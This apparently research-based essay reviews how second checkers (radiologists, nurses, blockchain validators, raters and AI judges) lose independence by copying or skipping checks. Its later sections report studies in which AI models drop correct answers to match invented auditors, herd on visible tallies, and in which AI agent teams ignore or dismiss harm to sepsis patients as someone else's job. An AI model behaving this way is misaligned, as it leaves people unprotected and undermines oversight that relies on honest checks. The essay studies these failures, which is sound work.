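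Some second readers can choose whether to look at the first opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined a Scottish service where second readers started out blinded but could open the first reader's decision and see who had made it. Across 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people, second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less with colleagues who had less.

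Some of this pattern could arise without influence, since an experienced second reader should catch more of a novice's mistakes. But if two people read independently, how often they agree shouldn't depend on who reads first. For four of the ten readers the team could test, agreement with the same partners changed significantly with the reading order. This suggests that second readers sometimes looked at the first decision and deferred to it, though the service did not record when they looked.

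De Vries and colleagues found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it found. They note that the figures for pairs who had read few cases together varied too much to rule out a link.

Their measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it can also mislead when recalls are rare. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) shows this with data on 401,682 English women. Blinded readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, yet kappa was about 0.62 for both. Comparing the same partners in both orders should reduce this problem, because their recall rates are likely to be similar in either order.

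The data from Quinn and colleagues also show how much readers agree when neither can see the other's decision. Among the 5,577 women who had been screened before and had a cancer diagnosed at this screen or by the end of the next one, first readers passed 50% and second readers passed 48%. Both readers passed 44% of the women, compared with the 24% expected if their misses had been independent. Many of these cancers were probably invisible or absent when the readers looked, so even perfect effort would not have revealed them. A clinic whose two readers miss the same cancers could easily mistake this for copying.

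A recent simulation tested more directly how second readers respond to a first reader's mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, many of whom had cancer, along with marks from a first reader that was either a person or an AI program. The radiologists cleared 193 of the 394 false alarms in the first readings but caught only 20 of the 52 missed cancers. They may have caught so few because finding a missed cancer requires searching the whole image again, not just checking a marked spot. The missed cancers may also have been unusually hard to see. Since every second reader saw the marks, the experiment can't show how many of those cancers they would have caught without them.

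### Two nurses and one dose

When two nurses check a drug on a hospital ward, the second often learns the first nurse's result before she starts. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the drug and works out the dose without hearing the other's result. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for instance by holding up a syringe and asking whether it contains five millilitres.

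Hospitals seldom explain why the difference between independent and primed checks matters. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, collected policies from 94 of the organisations that run English hospitals, and most of the policies neither stressed nor explained independence. Only three of the 13 studies in a systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reported whether and how they had distinguished the two kinds of check. The review found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors.

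Johanna Westbrook led a team that watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital's policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses (Westbrook, 2026, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*). Nurses checked about 1% of these doses truly independently and shared information on 93%.

Where the policy required a second check, doses that received one had 72 errors per 100 and the others had 71. The team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, which is why the rates are so high. Only 231 doses lacked a full second check, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Just 36 of the required checks were independent, too few to show whether priming explained the lack of a measured benefit.

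Where the policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check, doses that two nurses checked had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37. Perhaps nurses ask for a second check when they have a particular doubt, and their colleagues then take the request seriously. A check required hundreds of times a day gives the second nurse no such reason to look closely.

Westbrook's team then ran a trial in which 82 nurses prepared medicines containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Pairs detected 78% of the errors and nurses checking alone detected 66%. But Westbrook reports that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when they worked in a pair, based on comparing each nurse's solo checks with those made as the first member of a pair. The team took this drop as evidence of social loafing.

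The drop explains only part of the pairs' shortfall. If each nurse caught 66% of errors and missed them independently, a pair would catch about 89%. If each nurse were 10% less likely to catch an error, the pair would still catch about 84%. The remaining shortfall suggests that some errors were hard for both nurses to notice. The trial measured only detection, so it can't show whether a first checker who missed an error had looked less carefully or had been distracted by working with someone else.

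Checking independently in pairs helped experienced nurses much more than newer ones. Nurses with at least five years' experience detected 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs. Newer nurses detected 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They did 26% better alone than as the first member of a pair, so they appear to have relied more on the second check. Deference may add to the problem on real wards. In interviews cited by Cymek, health workers described neglecting double-checks under time pressure and deferring to authority.

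Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She estimates that second checks take about 300 hours of nursing time a day in one children's hospital, which nurses could use for other work, such as noticing when a patient is getting worse. She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk drugs and had no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months.

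Her evidence is strongest against the primed check that nurses usually perform. The trial gives some reason to keep independent checks, at least between experienced nurses, but participants overwhelmingly told the researchers that nurses have no time for independent checks on a busy ward.

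## Networks that pay validators whose scores are public

Blockchain networks have to put a price on a careful second check, which hospitals rarely do. A blockchain is a public record that many strangers' computers maintain, and its software pays or fines those strangers under published rules. Anyone can therefore work out when a checker would earn more by skipping a check. On some networks, anyone can also read what each checker reported.

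### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma. On Bitcoin, and on Ethereum at the time, computers called miners race to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. Miners are supposed to check a rival's block before building on it, but *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that nobody pays them for the check and that it delays them in the race. A miner who skips it gets a head start and loses out only if the block is invalid.

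Many Bitcoin miners took that risk in 2015. *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* (Wilcox, 2015), a post to the developers' mailing list, blamed unverified mining for letting invalid versions of the record persist that July. Garzik (2015) replied that the miners with invalid blocks had lost bitcoin as a result. That loss had not been enough to make them check.

Suppose a check costs $1, always detects an error, and earns $300 if it finds one. If one claim in 100 is wrong, a check earns $3 on average, so it is worthwhile. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, it earns 30 cents on average, and a checker who cares only about money will skip it.

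Adding checkers can also weaken the incentive to check, because they have to share the reward. At an error rate of one in 100, five people who all check earn 60 cents each for $1 of work, so some will stop. If they all behave alike, each ends up checking about 59% of the time, and all five miss about 1.1% of the errors, while a lone checker would miss none. With 20 people, each checks about 14% of the time and 4.5% of errors get through. The reward pays for at most three checks per claim however many people there are, and spreading those checks among more people makes it more likely that nobody checks a given claim.

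### When cheats respond to checking

In that example, the error rate was fixed. On a blockchain, people may submit false claims on purpose, and they have more reason to do so when fewer people check. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checkers report only "Success" or "Fail", no payment rule can sustain an outcome in which submitters and checkers are always honest. If nobody cheats, "Success" is always the right report, so checkers can give it without checking, and cheating then becomes profitable.

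A rollup does a blockchain's heavy computing elsewhere and posts only the claimed result. Other participants, called validators, can redo the computation and prove a false claim wrong, so one honest checker is enough to stop a theft. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) works out how often the party posting results cheats and how often validators check.

In the simplest version, an asserter posts a claim and one checker decides whether to check it at cost C. An asserter caught lying loses a deposit R to the checker. If a false claim gets through, the asserter gains U and the checker loses L. Neither side can afford to be predictable, so both choose at random. The checker is indifferent between checking and skipping, and the asserter between lying and telling the truth, when

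chance of a false claim = C/(R + L)

chance of a check = U/(R + U)

In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, the checker loses $100,000 if a false claim gets through, and $1 billion is available to steal. With these numbers, about one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the checker checks 99.9% of the time.

The second formula implies that a larger reward for catching a false claim reduces checking. The reward comes out of the asserter's deposit, so raising it makes asserters lie less, leaving the checker less to find. If the deposit doubles to $2 million, false claims become about half as common, but each is twice as likely to go unchecked. The overall chance of a theft rises by about 5%.

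More validators make theft more likely as well, as the same example shows:

| Validators who could check | Chance that each one checks | False claims per million | Chance that a false claim gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 5.3 | 0.1% |

The last column stays the same because asserters lie more whenever their chance of success rises above 0.1%, and validators respond by checking more. False claims become more common because validators share the reward, so checking is worthwhile only when there are more lies to catch. A theft is nearly six times as likely with 12 validators as with one, though still very rare.

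Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few validators as possible, while allowing for some to go offline. If two of the 12 validators go offline unexpectedly, a false claim becomes roughly three times as likely to get through. If a rollup has only one validator and it goes offline, nobody checks the claims.

*opML* (2024) finds the same dilemma when a blockchain accepts the results of machine-learning models and derives the same formula for how often the submitter cheats.

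In these calculations, validators can't see what the others do before they act. Mamageishvili and Felten note that if they could, silence from the others might encourage them to stay silent too. A validator would also be tempted to wait until the last second, expose a false claim and collect the silent validators' penalties. Silence is hard to interpret anyway, because validators post nothing whether they have checked a true claim or haven't checked at all.

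### Challenges that force validators to do the work

The network's designer can keep validators checking by deliberately posting false claims, much as airports insert fake weapons into baggage images. In the example with one checker, checking every claim would be worthwhile if slightly more than one claim in 1.1 million were false.

Mamageishvili and Felten's other proposal makes silence informative. The asserter first publishes a random challenge and keeps the claimed result hidden. Each validator combines the challenge, its own secret key and the result of the computation into one number. If the number falls below a threshold, the validator must post a short message. Otherwise it must stay silent.

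A validator who skips the computation doesn't know which to do. Watching the others doesn't help, because each has a different key and so a different answer. When the asserter later reveals the challenge's secret value, the network can identify anyone who responded wrongly and take the stake they put down to take part.

If the stake is $100,000 and a check costs $1, the challenge needs to require a message only once in 100,000 claims to make checking better than skipping, provided the payment for posting covers the cost of posting. The network must still pay at least $1 per claim on average, plus a return on the stake, or validators will leave. *Looking for Attention* (2025) also proposes randomised attention tests for rollup validators.

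However, a validator needs only the result to pass the challenge, so two validators who trusted each other could do the computation once and share it. The method also works only if every honest check produces exactly the same output, as a computation does. Two careful reviewers of a legal brief would write different notes, so a panel could use such a challenge only for parts of the work with an exact answer, such as a recalculated dose.

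### Copied scores on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network made up of many subnets, each with its own task. On each subnet, "miners" run AI models and validators score their work. Lui and Sun (2025) explain in *Bittensor Protocol* that 41% of newly issued tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnets' owners. Validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus, which is a median weighted by each validator's stake. Unless a subnet hides them, the scores are public, so a validator can see other validators' scores and earn more by matching the consensus.

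Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains how copiers came to earn more than validators who did the work. If three validators with equal stakes give a miner 50, 60 and 70 points, the consensus is 60. A copier who waits for the scores and submits 60 agrees with it perfectly, while two of the three who evaluated the miner are ten points off. A different validator may be in the middle for the next miner, but the copier matches the consensus every time.

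Some copiers may have had little choice. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with small stakes. A new validator can't score those miners properly, so it copies until its returns attract other people's stakes.

There is little evidence of how common copying has been. Opentensor, which developed the network, reported in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) that it had seen some validators copy and earn at least as much as the others. Bittensor describes "many large weight copiers" in the past, but neither source gives a number. Opentensor explains that copiers are hard to count because an honest validator with a slow connection can look like one. If two validators' scores change in similar ways over time, each can also look like a delayed copy of the other.

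Lui and Sun analysed 6.7 million daily records from 64 subnets up to February 2025 but did not count copiers. They found that validators' rewards correlated at about 0.5 with closeness to the consensus and at 0.80 to 0.95 with stake. They suggest discouraging copying by paying validators more for closeness to the consensus. But copiers do best on closeness, so this would probably encourage copying while scores are visible.

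They also found that in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of participants held most of the stake. Where one or two validators dominate the consensus in this way, everyone who copies it relies on their checks.

### Sealed scores

Bittensor uses commit-reveal to counter copying. Each validator first submits a sealed score, and the network opens the scores only after a delay. A validator that copies others therefore has to use old scores, which will be far from the new consensus if the miners' performance has changed.

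Opentensor simulated this with about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. It added an imaginary validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest visible consensus. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's return per token below that of the median validator. Five of them needed only 72 minutes, while two needed almost 23 hours. On the other ten, no simulated delay was long enough.

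Sealing did not make copying unprofitable, even where it worked. A copier who gives up can lend its stake to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the return. Copying is therefore better whenever it earns more than 82% of the median return, and it did on all 30 subnets. On five of them, a long delay cut the copier's return only to about 95% of the median. Opentensor expected that sealing would mainly lead other people to stop lending stakes to copiers.

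Bittensor acknowledges that nothing can prevent copying if miners' rankings barely change, because old scores remain accurate. Sealing verdicts should work better for a panel that judges each case once, because earlier verdicts are about different cases.

Because validators had to reveal their own scores, the first versions also let them wait to see the others' and then reveal theirs only if it would help them. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes how the fourth version prevents this with encryption that unlocks automatically. In August 2026, the feature was still off by default, and each subnet's owner decided whether to use it. None of these documents compares how many real validators copied before and after a subnet adopted it.

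Sealing also delays the feedback that miners use to improve. Inference Labs' *Proof of Weights* (2024), a draft proposal, would instead make validators prove cryptographically that they had run the subnet's scoring program. Inference Labs concedes that a validator could feed the program invented data chosen to produce the consensus score. The proof would then be valid even though the validator had not looked at the miners' work.

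### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the truth

Sealing scores stops validators from copying them, but validators can still earn money by guessing what others will say. Peer prediction is a family of methods designed to make honest reporting profitable when nobody will ever establish which answer was right.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the original version, in which the system converts each rater's report into a prediction of what another rater will report, and pays her according to how good the prediction is. With the 80% checks of the earlier examples, a rater whose check favours approval should expect another honest rater to approve 68% of the time. If she reports truthfully, the system makes that prediction for her, so she does best to be honest if others are. The organiser can scale up the payments until they cover the effort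 of checking.

The scheme's weakness is that a rater does best by being honest only if the other raters are honest. For example, under a simpler rule that pays 1 whenever two raters agree, two honest raters are paid 68% of the time, but two who approve everything without looking are paid every time and save themselves the effort.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes the extra profit from blind approval. It estimates how often the two raters would agree by chance, using their reports on other tasks, and subtracts that from the payment. The table shows average payments under both rules, without deducting anything for effort.

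| What raters do | 1 for each match | Match minus chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All check and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| All approve without looking | 1 | 0 |
| One checks and the other copies her visible report | 1 | 0.5 |
| All judge by the same worthless cue | 1 | 0.5 |

The third row shows why these schemes need blinded reports. Copied verdicts vary from case to case just as honest ones do, so subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the profit from copying. The copier does no work and earns almost three times as much as an honest rater does when all the raters are honest.

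Even with blinded reports, everyone doing nothing can be an equilibrium. If all the other raters approve every answer, a rater who checks agrees with them no more often than chance, so she earns nothing for her effort. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2023) that this problem arises under any payment rule in their model of jurors who care only about money. Their real-world example is Kleros, a blockchain service that settles disputes by majority vote and rewards jurors who vote with the majority.

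They also show that every equilibrium in which jurors are mostly right has a counterpart in which they are mostly wrong. If every juror who puts in effort votes against her own conclusion, they agree as often as before and earn the same. Past cases can help jurors settle on the mostly correct equilibrium, because a juror can compare earlier outcomes with her own opinion of those cases. In simulations where most jurors were well informed, suitable payments led to correct decisions.

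In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) apply peer prediction to the verifier's dilemma. They design payments that make honest checking an equilibrium even when no one knows the truth and checks sometimes give the wrong result.

### Random checks against known answers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that a student who grades classmates' essays can see their length and formatting at a glance. If everyone grades by length, their grades agree more often than honest grades would. Gao and colleagues prove that no general payment rule based only on the raters' reports can rule this out, because the reports don't show whether raters agree about quality or about length.

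Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if each task has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater, full effort is essentially the only equilibrium under their payment rule. But they assume that raters who make no effort can do no better than guess independently, so their result doesn't cover raters who all rely on a shared cue such as length.

Gao and colleagues recommend dropping peer prediction once trusted answers are available. The organiser instead compares a random sample of reports with trusted answers and pays a flat fee for the rest. Suppose a check costs 0.05 and the payment for a sampled report is again its match with the truth minus chance agreement. That payment is 0.30 for an honest report and 0 for one based on the cue, so checking is worthwhile if the organiser samples more than one report in six, whatever the other raters do.

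If she pays for agreement on the other reports, she has to sample about 60% of reports before honest raters do better as a group than raters who follow the cue. Payment for agreement rewards following the cue on every unsampled report, and the random checks have to offset that reward.

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful on a large scale. How wasteful they are depends mostly on how much money someone can gain or lose on each check. If the payment for a sampled report is ten times larger, checking one report in 60 is enough. Opentensor similarly suggests occasional tests with known answers on Bittensor, with penalties that grow as the tests become rarer, but leaves the idea for future work. A teacher has less freedom to give each sampled grade more weight, because a few of them could then decide whether a student passes.

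Gao and colleagues cite several peer prediction experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. Gao and colleagues also report that a system with random checks and flat credit worked well over three years in a large university class.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when the supervisor is too weak to judge their answers directly. An answer earns credit for helping to predict other models' answers, on the theory that truthful, informative answers help more. The paper reports that the method is effective and resists deception, even by models stronger than the supervisor.

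The result of Gao and colleagues suggests that such a method is most likely to fail when models share a false belief or a bias toward long answers, because they can then predict each other well without being right. An organiser could check for this by including some questions with known answers and comparing the models' peer-prediction scores with their accuracy.

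## AI judges and agent teams that see one another's work

AI judges make many of the same mistakes even when they cannot see one another's verdicts. How much harm visible verdicts can do to a panel therefore depends on how independent its judges were to begin with.

### How much independence there is to lose

Kohli had nine AI models classify 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of Llama 4, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged alone. For each pair, the answer chosen most often by 100 people counted as correct.

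Kohli recorded a 1 for each wrong answer a model gave and a 0 for each right one, then calculated the correlation φ between the records of every two models. φ is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if both get exactly the same pairs wrong. The average φ was 0.391. The models were wrong 32% of the time on average, and at this correlation, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 59% of the time.

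A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, n_eff, for a panel of k judges:

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

An average of k correlated verdicts is as noisy as an average of n_eff independent ones. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.128, or about 2.2. More judges would barely help, because n_eff can't exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. With five judges n_eff is about 1.95, and with a hundred it would be about 2.5.

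The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair (φ = 0.60), compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and cut the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

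Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth 1.99 votes on another test, in which judges chose the better of two responses and the right choice was fixed in advance.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an even larger overlap on harder cases, selected because a separate decision model had confidently got them wrong. Language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. This selection may also include some cases where the official label is wrong and the models are right.

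Blinding can't remove these shared errors, but they do reduce how much accuracy is lost when judges copy one another. If all nine models had copied whichever one happened to vote first, the panel would have been right about 67.5% of the time, the average for a single model. That is 4.5 percentage points below the actual majority's accuracy. Independent judges would have lost more than 26 points by copying.

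Copying the right judge could even have improved accuracy. On a second set of sentence pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time, while the majority verdict was right 77.7% of the time. But an organiser can only know which judge to put first by testing the judges on cases with known answers.

Some current panels have judges reach their first verdicts separately. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 assess each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra settles any disagreement. This prevents the first three from copying each other, but if they all make the same mistake, the case never reaches the fourth.

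### An earlier score in the prompt

In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a random low score from an earlier review lowered the grades given by seven of eight AI judges. It also reduced the share of texts that passed, by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1. The other judges were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and three versions of Llama 3. The 192,000 calls all used the same 20 texts, so the results are precise for those texts but may not hold as well for others.

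It is less clear that the judges moved towards the number they were shown, as people did with the wheel of fortune. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 was 93% likely to give a 5 when the prompt included no earlier score. When the prompt included one, it almost always gave a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have treated any failing score as a sign that the text had a fault. On a summarising task, however, the same model gave higher grades after higher earlier scores. The prompts that showed a score also gave the attempt number, which could explain part of the effect.

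On that summarising task, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 with the warning to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 when the team asked the model to assess each criterion step by step before grading.

The team also used 441 real cases in which a company had to decide whether messages complied with its rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it couldn't see the wrong label but only 11.3% when it could, a relative drop of 48%.

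For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the team showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label chosen at random. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, GPT-4.1 was right 74.4% of the time whether or not it saw the wrong label. The warning helped less on the classifier's own errors, of which GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% without the label and 22.5% with it. Anyone who relies on a warning should therefore test it on their own task.

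Every label GPT-4.1 saw in these tests was wrong, so the results show how much damage a wrong verdict can do, but not whether seeing all the classifier's labels would make GPT-4.1 less accurate overall. The classifier was right about half the time, and its correct labels might have prevented some mistakes.

A judge's own previous verdict can also affect its next one, but by making the opposite verdict more likely. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single prompt, and did this for 200 random orderings of the proposals. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar patterns.

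Up to 3.4 points of that 6.4-point gap could arise because each proposal appears only once in a batch, so after the judge accepts a good one, fewer good ones remain. The rest suggests that the judge contrasts each proposal with the one before it. A panel can avoid this contrast by giving every case its own prompt.

### The same answer with and without other opinions

When AI agents discuss a question and a judge rates one agent's answer, the discussion can change both the answer and the rating. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated the two effects in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. They had an AI model answer a question, showed it the views of six named people and asked it to answer again. AI judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without the views and once with them. The researchers wrote the views themselves, making all six right, all six wrong, or three right and three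 wrong.

Wrong views changed the answers more than right ones did. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the estimated chance that an answer supported a particular false claim was 14% when the model saw no views. The chance rose to 33% when it saw six wrong views and fell to 9% when it saw six right ones.

The judges reacted differently to the six people's views. Mistral 7B rated the same answers higher than it had without the views when the people were right, and lower when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the reverse. Qwen2.5 7B showed almost no consistent shift on these questions. A panel that mixed such judges and reported only their average rating could look unaffected even though most of its members had changed their ratings.

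These shifts don't show which judges followed the crowd, because the measure doesn't account for whether an answer agreed with the six people. Suppose all six repeat a myth. One judge might raise its rating of an answer that repeats the myth, because everyone agrees. Another might raise its rating of an answer that rejects the myth, because that answer looks good by comparison. Both judges would show the same shift, but only the first would be following the crowd.

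Showing the judges the correct answer had a much clearer effect. Without it, the four open models, which also served as judges, gave known right answers an average of 3.9 and known wrong answers 2.3. With it, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. A panel would do better to give its judges evidence about the answer than opinions of it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a panel of strong judges who see each other's verdicts, because most of its judges were small models and the judges saw the opinions of invented people.

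### Tallies among thousands of agents

Small early differences can also build up when agents see a running tally. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with 48 newly generated songs. Each AI agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In some runs, agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For each of 13 models, the team ran eight separate populations of 720 agents with the songs in random order and the tally beside them, and eight more with the songs sorted by tally.

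Different groups of agents running on the same model made almost the same recommendations overall when they saw no tallies, but different songs became popular in different groups when they did. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no tally did. This was true of all 13 models when the songs were sorted by tally, and of 12 when the order was random.

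Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less. With sorted lists, the recommendations of non-reasoning models moved 3.2 times as far as those of reasoning models from what agents chose without tallies. GPT-5 herded about as much as the people in the original experiment, while the small model Gemma 3 4B herded far more. The comparison with people is rough because they listened to music and the agents only read lyrics.

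Agents saw the tallies before they chose which songs to read, so the tallies could affect which songs they read as well as which they recommended. Similarly, if reviewers can choose which cases to open, a tally might lead them to recheck popular cases and leave others unchecked. The experiment can't show a loss of accuracy, because no recommendation was right or wrong, or a drop in effort, because every agent had to read four songs.

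### What two simulated auditors do

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for social loafing in AI models. They asked each model to find an identification number by linking three facts scattered through a computer log. The prompt included a wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess. They also told the model that named AI auditors would evaluate its answer and correct any errors, though no auditors existed.

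In every prompt that mentioned two or more auditors, they had all agreed on the wrong number. The task was the same throughout, but the team surrounded it with text from three different benchmarks. The table shows how often each model gave the right number.

| Model | Surrounding text | No auditors | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA (research questions) | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
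| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench (software problems) | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge (conversations) | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
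| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

The auditors had essentially no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the collapse does not happen in all AI models. The wrong number's presence in the prompt does not explain the collapse by itself, because the number was also there when there were no auditors. In Hu and Qu's experiment, by contrast, an unattributed wrong answer caused most of the damage, though the text repeated that answer six times.

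Shehata and Li conclude that reasoning can break down once there are two auditors. But the claim that auditors agree also first appears with two auditors, and Shehata and Li never tested a single auditor who endorsed the wrong number. The agreement may therefore matter far more than the number of auditors. Going from two to five auditors mostly made the models more accurate.

The single auditor provides a cleaner test of free riding because the model expects someone to correct its mistakes but has no verdict to copy. In eight of the nine rows, accuracy changed by no more than four percentage points. The exception is GPT-5.4 with the conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. It adopted the wrong number only 7% of the time, so copying can't explain the fall. It might have left the work to the auditor or responded to the surrounding conversation instead of the task.

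A model that gives the auditors' number may have worked out the right one and dropped it, or it may never have done the work. To find out which, Shehata and Li examined the models' written reasoning. Another AI model scored how many of the three facts the reasoning cited, from 1 for none to 5 for all three. With the software text, GPT-5.4 scored 4.94 when there were no auditors and 3.40 when there were two. With two auditors, it still cited much of the evidence but gave the right number only 23% of the time.

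This suggests that GPT-5.4 sometimes found the right answer and then discarded it. Shehata and Li divide the citation score by five and call the result 68% internal validity, which is too high because reasoning that cites nothing would still count as 20% valid. They also compare averages, so the figures don't show how often a single response contained the full solution but gave the wrong number.

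The written reasoning is even less useful for finding work that a model never did. On the research questions with no auditors, GPT-5.4 was right every time but scored only 1.07 for citing evidence, so it had evidently done the work without writing it down. Shehata and Li accept that reasoning with few citations doesn't show that a model skipped the work. Their "loafing rate" is the share of responses that adopt the wrong number, which measures conformity rather than effort.

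The paper also presents a "Sovereignty Decay Law" for how independence falls under social pressure. It starts from the equation

dS/dL = −(H/γ)S

S is the chance that the model sticks to its own conclusion, L is the social pressure, H is the difficulty of the task and γ is the model's resistance. The equation assumes that each additional unit of pressure removes the same proportion of the remaining independence. Solving it gives

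S = S₀·e^(−HL/γ)

where S₀ is the model's independence without pressure. The exponential decay follows from the assumption, and Shehata and Li say that the data don't single out this form. They also work out how much pressure each auditor exerts by assuming that lower accuracy means more pressure, so the same accuracy figures can't independently confirm the law.

Even the order of the auditors' names affected accuracy, though it gave the model no additional evidence about the number. On the research questions, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 61% of the time when it listed GPT first.

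### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can neglect checking even when they can't see any verdicts to copy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine on tasks that forced a choice between safety and business goals. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the project into eight parts, one for each programmer. The programmers could all see the shared files, but in the basic arrangement they couldn't message each other.

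In one task, the agents wrote a program to select which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both requirements. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program selected for treatment.

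Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent on the same model. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, found that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed a problem ignored it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said it was someone else's job.

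The researchers then estimated how much of the safety gap was associated with these behaviours. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The table shows how the gap shrinks as the analysis adjusts for each behaviour in turn.

| Behaviours taken into account | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing the complete program | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 points |
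| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

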